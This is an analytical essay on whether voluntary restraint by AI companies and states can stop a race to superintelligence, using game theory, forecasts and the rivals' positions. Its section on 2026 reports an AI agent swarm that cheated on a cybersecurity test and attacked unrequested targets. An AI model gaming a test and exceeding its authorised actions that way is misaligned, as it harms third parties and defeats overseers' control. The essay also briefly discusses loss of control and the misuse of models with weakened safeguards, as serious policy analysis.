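# Whether voluntary restraint by AI developers can prevent a race to superintelligence when states and malicious actors are involved

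## What voluntary restraint means and why it is hard to sustain

Voluntary restraint means slowing, limiting or giving up AI development when no law compels it. Some of the leading AI companies have called for it or begun to practise it because they fear building systems that nobody can control. Restraint is hard to sustain because rival firms, governments and people who want to cause mass harm may continue the work. The careful developer would then have given up its lead and perhaps gained very little safety.

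### Superintelligence, frontier developers and races

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do better research. The first developer to automate AI research in this way might quickly pull away from the others.

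A frontier developer is a company or state programme able to train the most capable AI models. The best-known are currently companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but governments may join them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state or company as racing if its main motive in developing AI is to get to AGI before the others. By this definition, a company that builds quickly because customers pay for better models is not racing, although its rivals might find it hard to tell the difference. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Without that prize, the loser may recover from coming second. The case for racing also assumes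 that some other actor is racing already or soon will be. Restraint could in principle change this, since each side judges the other partly by what it sees the other do.

### Forms of restraint and ways to bring it about

Abstention means declining to build superintelligence at all. A pause stops the work temporarily; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for one in an open letter of March 2023. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Its most prominent advocate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them act as intended), and he wants outside evaluators to confirm it.

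Restraint varies in who takes part as well as in how far it goes. It is unilateral when one developer slows down regardless of what the others do, and coordinated when several slow down, each expecting the others to do the same. Governments can also enforce restraint by law, which makes it involuntary for companies. It remains voluntary for great powers, because nobody can compel them to sign a treaty or remain in one, so states face the same difficulty as companies. Amodei's plan draws on all three approaches, with a step for Anthropic alone, a step for companies in democracies and a global one.

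Arguments about restraint often go wrong because people apply an objection to one version of it to another. The objection that China would carry on is serious if an American company abstains permanently and alone. It is much weaker if the same company takes two extra months for safety tests while comfortably ahead, and weaker still against a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can check. The objection that a few weeks' delay achieves nothing applies to mild pacing but not to a long, enforced halt. Amodei accepts one version and rejects another. He asks for slower progress now but thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

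### The incentive problem

The usual case against restraint is that if we don't build superintelligence, a rival will, and that would be worse. This argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the two sides are frontier developers A and B. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

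| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use nearly the same payoffs to represent the pro-racing view, which they go on to reject. They give a party that holds back alone 0 instead of 1, but point out that only the order of the payoffs matters. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the same framework.

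Racing alone is worth 4, more than mutual restraint, only to a developer that expects to control what it builds. A developer that reaches superintelligence first and then loses control of it gains nothing and suffers the consequences along with everyone else. If that outcome is likely enough and bad enough, racing alone becomes worth less than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each.

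| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B holds back, restraint brings A 4 and racing only 3; if B races, A does better to race as well, for 2 against 1. Let *p* be the probability, as A sees it, that B will restrain itself. The expected value of each choice to A is then:

- Restraint: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
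- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2. So a purely self-interested developer should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do so.

The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs used here. If being the only one to hold back is worth 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises to two thirds. Fear of losing therefore raises how much trust restraint requires, but it does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the type of game depends instead on how the gains from winning compare with the harm from losing control. On its assumptions, if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make the race a stag hunt. If the two are equally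 large, the chance must be 50%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that superintelligence presents states with a "trust dilemma", in which cooperation is both preferable and achievable.

Someone who thinks the danger is slight may see the race as what game theorists call Deadlock, in which both sides do better when both race than when both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) distinguishes Deadlock from games that pose a dilemma. In Deadlock, restraint is simply a waste. I suspect two people can therefore agree entirely about how China or a rival company will behave and still disagree about restraint, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

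Both tables also have only two players. With several rivals, a developer has to consider the probability that every rival close enough to win will hold back. If there are seven such rivals, each 90% likely to hold back and each deciding independently, the chance that all seven do is about 48%, just below the threshold. Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and one developer's restraint or defection may lead others to do the same.

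Even when all sides prefer mutual restraint, they face a commitment problem because none can be sure the others will keep a promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking its promise, so someone has to change the incentives, for instance with penalties. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the others are complying would be enough, which is why the LessWrong essay identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

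### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A swarm of AI agents, cheating on a cybersecurity test, had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but the incident had a larger effect on the industry. By late August OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for asking the whole industry to slow down. Some employees also supported a slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on the game theory of the race, cites a July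 statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 staff of frontier AI companies.

Amodei's other reason was the speed of AI progress. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside estimate in November, after its researchers spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a version of the finding in which Anthropic appeared to have made as much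 progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Based on that pace, they forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown.

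The central figure is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could accelerate other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Still, nearly all of these figures indicate some acceleration, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

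Faster progress strengthens the reasons for restraint but also increases the competitive disadvantage of pausing. If a rival is also moving twice as fast as before, a three-month pause lets it make as much progress as it used to make in six months. Anthropic may illustrate this tension, since METR was recording the company's acceleration in the same weeks that its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. A prisoner's dilemma would produce this behaviour, but so would a stag hunt in which a developer is willing to slow down and is waiting for assurance that the others will too.

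### Four positions

The first position is that rivals will carry on, so a developer that holds back gives its lead to someone else, quite possibly someone less careful. The second is that a few malicious actors are enough to defeat restraint, however many responsible developers take part. The third is that restraint by the leading developers can work because it gives them time for safety research while they are still ahead. Amodei's call for pacing takes this position. The fourth is that only agreements enforced by governments are enough, because competitors will break their promises to each other under pressure.

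## The case that rival companies and states will carry on

People who think restraint is futile often agree that the dangers are real. Their point is that a developer that holds back removes itself from the race without ending it. Spelled out, this replacement argument runs as follows:

1. Several developers are close together at the frontier.
2. Each of them has a great deal to gain from being first.
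3. If one stops, the others carry on and soon overtake it.
4. The developer that stopped then loses its influence over how the others build the technology.
5. Unilateral restraint therefore changes who builds superintelligence, but hardly changes when.

The developers most willing to stop are presumably the ones most worried about safety. If they stop, they leave the work to people who worry less, which could make matters worse.

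Anthropic has made this reasoning company policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the reason: if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI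 development*).

Anthropic returned to the point in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which says that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". The company expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Some people outside the AI companies agree. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thinks one lab pausing alone would accomplish little.

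### The argument from authoritarian rivals

American AI companies share a government, which could in principle make them slow down together, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. The argument that rivals will carry on is therefore harder to answer when the rivals are states. Even a perfect agreement among companies in democracies might only give an authoritarian state the lead.

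Amodei made both arguments in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democratic world slowed down, by agreement or by law, he argued that authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He did think democracies could slow down slightly. They could hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then use that time to build AI more carefully.

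By November Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, but he kept most of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His position has moved further than this wording suggests, since in his September essay he hoped that slowing down might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That is hard to reconcile with the January claim that substantial slowing is untenable.

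Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential earlier version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq an estimated 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and perhaps a lead of only months if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. He expects China to compete by building power plants and data centres faster than America and by stealing the key algorithms. He calls a treaty "fanciful" because any party could break out of it and gain a permanent advantage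 within months.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from similar premises but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary industry pauses cannot change this. It objects that a moratorium relies on the great powers halting when tests show that a model can do something hazardous, such as hacking or operating autonomously. Militaries want those capabilities, so a test result meant to trigger a pause could just as well attract funding. A treaty without verification would not help, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic makes the related point that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

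The argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues counts against voluntary restraint, but they do not conclude that America should race to superintelligence. They expect that China would sabotage or attack an American project to build it before the project succeeded, and they want states to use this threat to deter one another.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of frontier AI companies, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the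 frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The headline gives the count on the day of publication, which soon rose to 1,171. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites 1,386, presumably a later count. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists and Google's head of AI safety.

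The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel unable to stop alone. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if one company did stop, since none of the signatories has seen that. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, so it was not purely an employee protest. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved, which suggests he thinks they have some room to act despite the pressure.

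### How well the premises hold

Whether a rival overtakes a developer that pauses depends on how long the pause lasts compared with the developer's lead. The gaps between companies are small enough that a rival could plausibly overtake. The evidence on countries is more mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American compute, the total computing power of the chips in data centres, at about ten times China's and said the ratio was growing. Anthropic, in a paper on how the rivalry might stand in 2028, also describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial. Yet Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were closing the gap.

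A substantial lead weakens the argument, since a country that is well ahead can slow down somewhat without falling behind, though not indefinitely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

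The value of being first is also less certain than Aschenbrenner suggests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, we should assume that the United States will still control it. A defender of the argument could answer that the fear of a decisive advantage is enough to make governments race for one. Companies would race for the money even without that fear. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

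These incentives can change. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology make money. This is a good answer to Amodei's remark that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. But until such regulation exists, Karpf's argument does not help a company decide whether to pause.

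I think many critics of the argument would agree that one of its weaker parts is the assumption that rivals would behave the same way whatever the leader did.

The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes a scenario in which Anthropic stops capabilities work for three months, puts all its resources into safety, lets outsiders verify this and asks the other labs to join. The post argues that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have both said they would stop if the others did, and that laggards could not catch up much in that time. It cites as a precedent Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Claude Mythos model from general release, after which the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

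Commenters under the post were unconvinced. One called a unilateral pause an irreversible, one-time move with a very low chance of setting off a global pause, and thought Anthropic would do more good by gaining market share and using it to influence companies and governments. Another pointed out that the decision to withhold Mythos rested on a specific danger that outsiders could easily understand, whereas a pause over loss of control might look vague. The precedent is also imperfect because halting research would mean giving up the lead, not just some revenue from a finished model.

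Similar doubts apply to states. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke the arms race they were meant to prevent. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that describing AI as a national struggle helps to bring that struggle about. Both give good reasons to think that racing encourages rivals to race, but they don't show that holding back alone would make rivals slow down, since a rival might use the chance to get ahead.

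Amodei offers some evidence from hiring that a developer can influence its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he also says that this works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Both admissions weaken the replacement argument, because a developer that slowed down would keep some of its influence and might delay superintelligence by more than the argument implies.

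### If nobody can control the result

A developer has little to gain from being first if it then loses control of what it has built. Rivals may carry on anyway because they wrongly expect to keep control. The argument that they will carry on can therefore be correct without giving a careful developer a reason to join them.

Rivals may carry on even if they understand the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. By contrast, they report, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If several powers each accept the larger risk, AIs may end up in control instead of any of them.

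A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that Anthropic's place in the race matters little if alignment is either easy or very hard. If it is easy, whoever leads will manage it, since even a reckless company has no interest in losing control. If it is very hard, whoever leads will fail. This leaves out the middle case, in which alignment is possible but only with care, and the replacement argument is strongest in that case.

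A simple calculation clarifies the middle case. Let *c* be the chance that a careful developer loses control if it reaches superintelligence first, *r* the same chance for its rival, and *w* the probability that the careful developer is first. The overall risk is then *wc* + (1 − *w*)*r*. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| What the careful developer does | *w* | *c* | *r* | Overall risk |
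|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in at its present speed | 50% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Stops, and the rival carries on as before | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Stops, and the rival takes more care | 0% | – | 25% | 25% |
| Speeds up | 70% | 26% | 30% | 27% |

Stopping raises the risk by five percentage points if the rival carries on as before, but not if the rival, with nobody close behind, uses the extra time to cut its own risk to 25%. This could happen, since Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and resources from safety research. It is less likely if several other rivals keep up the pressure. The calculation leaves out any benefit from delay, which would count in favour of stopping.

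It also leaves out what the winner would do with a superintelligence it can control. The argument about states differs here from the one about companies. If alignment is easy, it may matter little for safety which American company comes first, but it would matter a great deal whether a dictatorship did. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could put down all opposition and stay in power permanently. The argument from authoritarian rivals is therefore strongest if superintelligence is easy to control, and loses its force if nobody can control it.

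### Staying in the race and speeding up

The argument that someone else will do it is at most a reason not to stop, and does not by itself justify going faster. In the last row of the table, the careful developer speeds up and becomes more likely to win, but cuts enough corners to raise the overall risk from 25% to about 27%. At a 70% chance of winning, speeding up reduces the risk only if *c* stays below about 23%, assuming the rival does not speed up in response.

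Several people who make this argument accept this limit. Amodei writes that his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic's scaling policy commits it to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lasts for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Lifland goes further and would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

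Those who want to speed up need further premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list some: AGI's enormous benefits would arrive sooner, and more powerful systems would give alignment researchers better material to study. Aschenbrenner argues that a bigger lead gives more room for caution later. America could "cash in" part of a two-year lead, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin and might win only a pyrrhic victory. This argument is coherent, but it works only if the leader eventually uses the lead to slow down, and each month of delay makes the next one harder to accept. It also requires a government that protects the lead. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

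### Who profits from the argument

Some of the argument's best-known proponents would lose a great deal of money if they rejected it. Karpf notes that when Amodei wrote his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In June, less than a week after confidentially filing for that sale, the company offered to pause if others did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Because of that condition, the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until the others accept.

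The companies' conflict of interest does not refute the argument, whose merits don't depend on who makes it. Bauschard and Lifland have no frontier model to sell, and both take seriously the danger that China will carry on. The conflict matters more where the argument rests on a company's judgement of itself. Outsiders can count chips and test published models to see how close the rivals are, but they have much less evidence for checking a company's conclusion that it is more careful than whoever would replace it.

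## The case that a few malicious actors are enough to defeat restraint

Rival companies and governments want to win the race and survive it. A malicious actor, meaning a person or group that wants to cause mass harm, may care about neither. The possibility that superintelligence kills everyone gives rivals a selfish reason to hold back, but it doesn't deter someone who wants everyone dead. Promises don't help much either, because rivals keep them partly to avoid retaliation or the loss of a deal they value, and a terrorist who expects to die in the attack fears neither. In terms of the payoff tables above, such a person does best by going ahead whatever the others do and however thorough the verification is.

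Malicious actors would also have an easier task than careful developers in one respect, because they would not need to solve alignment. If their aim is mass death, a superintelligence that nobody can control might be enough to achieve it.

The argument against restraint is that once enough people can build or use a catastrophically dangerous AI, one of them will, however well everyone else behaves. Its strength depends on how many such people there are and what they could do.

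### The apocalyptic residual

The best-known version of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks that if bombs had been easy to make, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

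Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no global institution can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today.

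The number of attackers needed to end civilisation depends on the weapon. If a semi-skilled team of five could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom would expect civilisation to end within a few years, because a single success would be enough. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how many attackers a future technology would require, so he doubts that reducing the number of dangerous people would help much. Halving that number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

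Bostrom treats arms races as a separate kind of vulnerability, in which ordinary incentives push powerful actors towards destructive choices. He thinks that one actor becoming more cautious may not help much in a race, and would do "basically nothing" where the danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Applying it to superintelligence also requires assuming that dangerous AI, unlike nuclear weapons, will become cheap and easy enough for small groups.

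### Who would want to destroy the world

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a doomsday button if every person on Earth had one. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This excludes states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it afterwards. Torres puts both North Korea and al-Qaeda in this group. Some religious groups come closer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to bring on a third world war, but it expected its members to survive. The Heaven's Gate cult in America wanted to leave the Earth, and 39 of its members killed themselves without attacking anyone else. Torres found no notable group that had combined the two aims.

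Torres worries more about people with private grudges, partly because there are probably more of them. The teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre wanted to kill and were ready to die, and Torres thinks they would have pressed the button.

Such people might also have goals other than extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Counting all four adds people like Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to end industrial society. But someone who hates technology as much as he did seems unlikely to spend years assembling a data centre to develop AI.

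### The arithmetic of many actors

Restraint can fail even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some irreversible step alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, one person's misjudgment is enough to cause the harm, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will misjudge. In one of their examples, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a moderately harmful step for a beneficial one. In a group of four, the chance that at least one person takes the step is then about 50%.

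The same formula works for malice and for error. If each of *N* actors goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that a given actor refrains is 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five actors each have a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With a hundred actors at 1% each, it is 63%. The result depends mainly on *N* times *p*, the expected number who go ahead. When that number reaches one, as it does with the hundred actors, the chance that nobody acts has fallen to a little over a third.

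*N* is likely to grow. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first known model trained at this scale came out in February 2025. If each model had a different owner and each owner had a 1% chance of doing something catastrophic, the total risk would rise from 26% with 30 models to 87% with 200. Keeping the total risk below 10% with 200 owners would require each owner's chance to be below about one in 1,900. But one company often trains several of these models, and companies with staff and investors are not a random sample of humanity, so these figures show only how quickly small risks add up.

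The actors are not independent, partly because they all face the same technical obstacles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI is too hard for any small group, and that otherwise each of 100 groups has a 2% chance of going ahead. Each group's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one acts is 43%, compared with 63% if the groups were independent, because they would all fail together if the technology were too hard. Actors also react to one another. One attack may inspire imitators, or it may lead to a crackdown that stops the next.

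Most importantly, what the leading developers publish, release and fail to protect affects both how many other actors have dangerous capabilities (*N*) and how likely those actors are to succeed (*p*). A calculation that holds *N* and *p* fixed therefore assumes that restraint makes no difference, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The difference between malice and error also affects which remedies work. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which people who are able to act hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by accepting a majority vote among everyone in the same position. Well-meaning frontier developers could follow such a rule, but it wouldn't restrain someone who doesn't care about the common good.

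### Whether malicious actors could build superintelligence

People who make this argument often conflate the claim that malicious actors could build superintelligence themselves with the claim that they could misuse models somebody else built. The evidence for the two claims is quite different, and so are their implications for restraint.

Building superintelligence is currently far beyond any terrorist group. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates up to July 2026 in which the most expensive single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The final run is also a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs for the models it released. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026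 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though not all of this was for training. A group would also need to obtain the hardware without attracting attention. A frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, writes Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

The claim therefore depends on costs falling. Developers keep reaching the same capability with less computing by improving algorithms and training data. If the cost of a fixed capability starts at *C* and falls by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a target *T* after ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*) years. Suppose the first superintelligence costs $10 billion to train, and a rich cult could afford $10 million. If costs fall threefold a year, the thousandfold drop takes about 6.3 years.

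Threefold may be too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the training computing needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Older estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023 that works out at 2.7 times. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how fast the least computing needed to match an existing capability has fallen. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Barnett works there.)

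AI chip performance per dollar has also grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The table multiplies this growth by the software gains.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years from $10 billion to $10 million, software gains alone | With cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 times | 1.8 | 1.6 |
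| 60 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The threefold fall in cost that gives 6.3 years is about what the slow end of Epoch AI's range implies once cheaper chips are included. On Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that only the richest companies could afford would become affordable to a wealthy cult in under three years.

There are good reasons to distrust this number. Anson Ho, who made the Epoch AI estimate, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says that his answer might change from day to day. Estimates in the studies he reviewed range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars, partly because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains, since developers can train models to do well on them.

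Even if the average rate of progress is right, a small group might not benefit from all of that progress, because some improvements work much better at large scale. In one experiment Ho describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one with a small amount of computing, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that amount. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data, including data that stronger models generate. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost, but only if the large one exists and the developer has access to its outputs.

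This last point weakens the falling-cost objection to restraint. Epoch AI notes that competitors in general avoid most of the cost of discovering a design when they copy a known one. But if the leading developers never build superintelligence, a malicious group has no design to copy and no stronger model to learn from. It would have to make the discoveries that the world's best-funded companies chose not to make. Ordinary AI research by others would still improve efficiency, so the leaders' restraint would not keep the cost high forever. But the years in the table are counted from when somebody first reaches the capability, and restraint can postpone that date.

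### Whether malicious actors could misuse existing models

A malicious group doesn't need to train a model if it can use someone else's. It could pay for an ordinary account and try to get around the safeguards, download an open-weight model and remove them, or steal a model. Barnett points out that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

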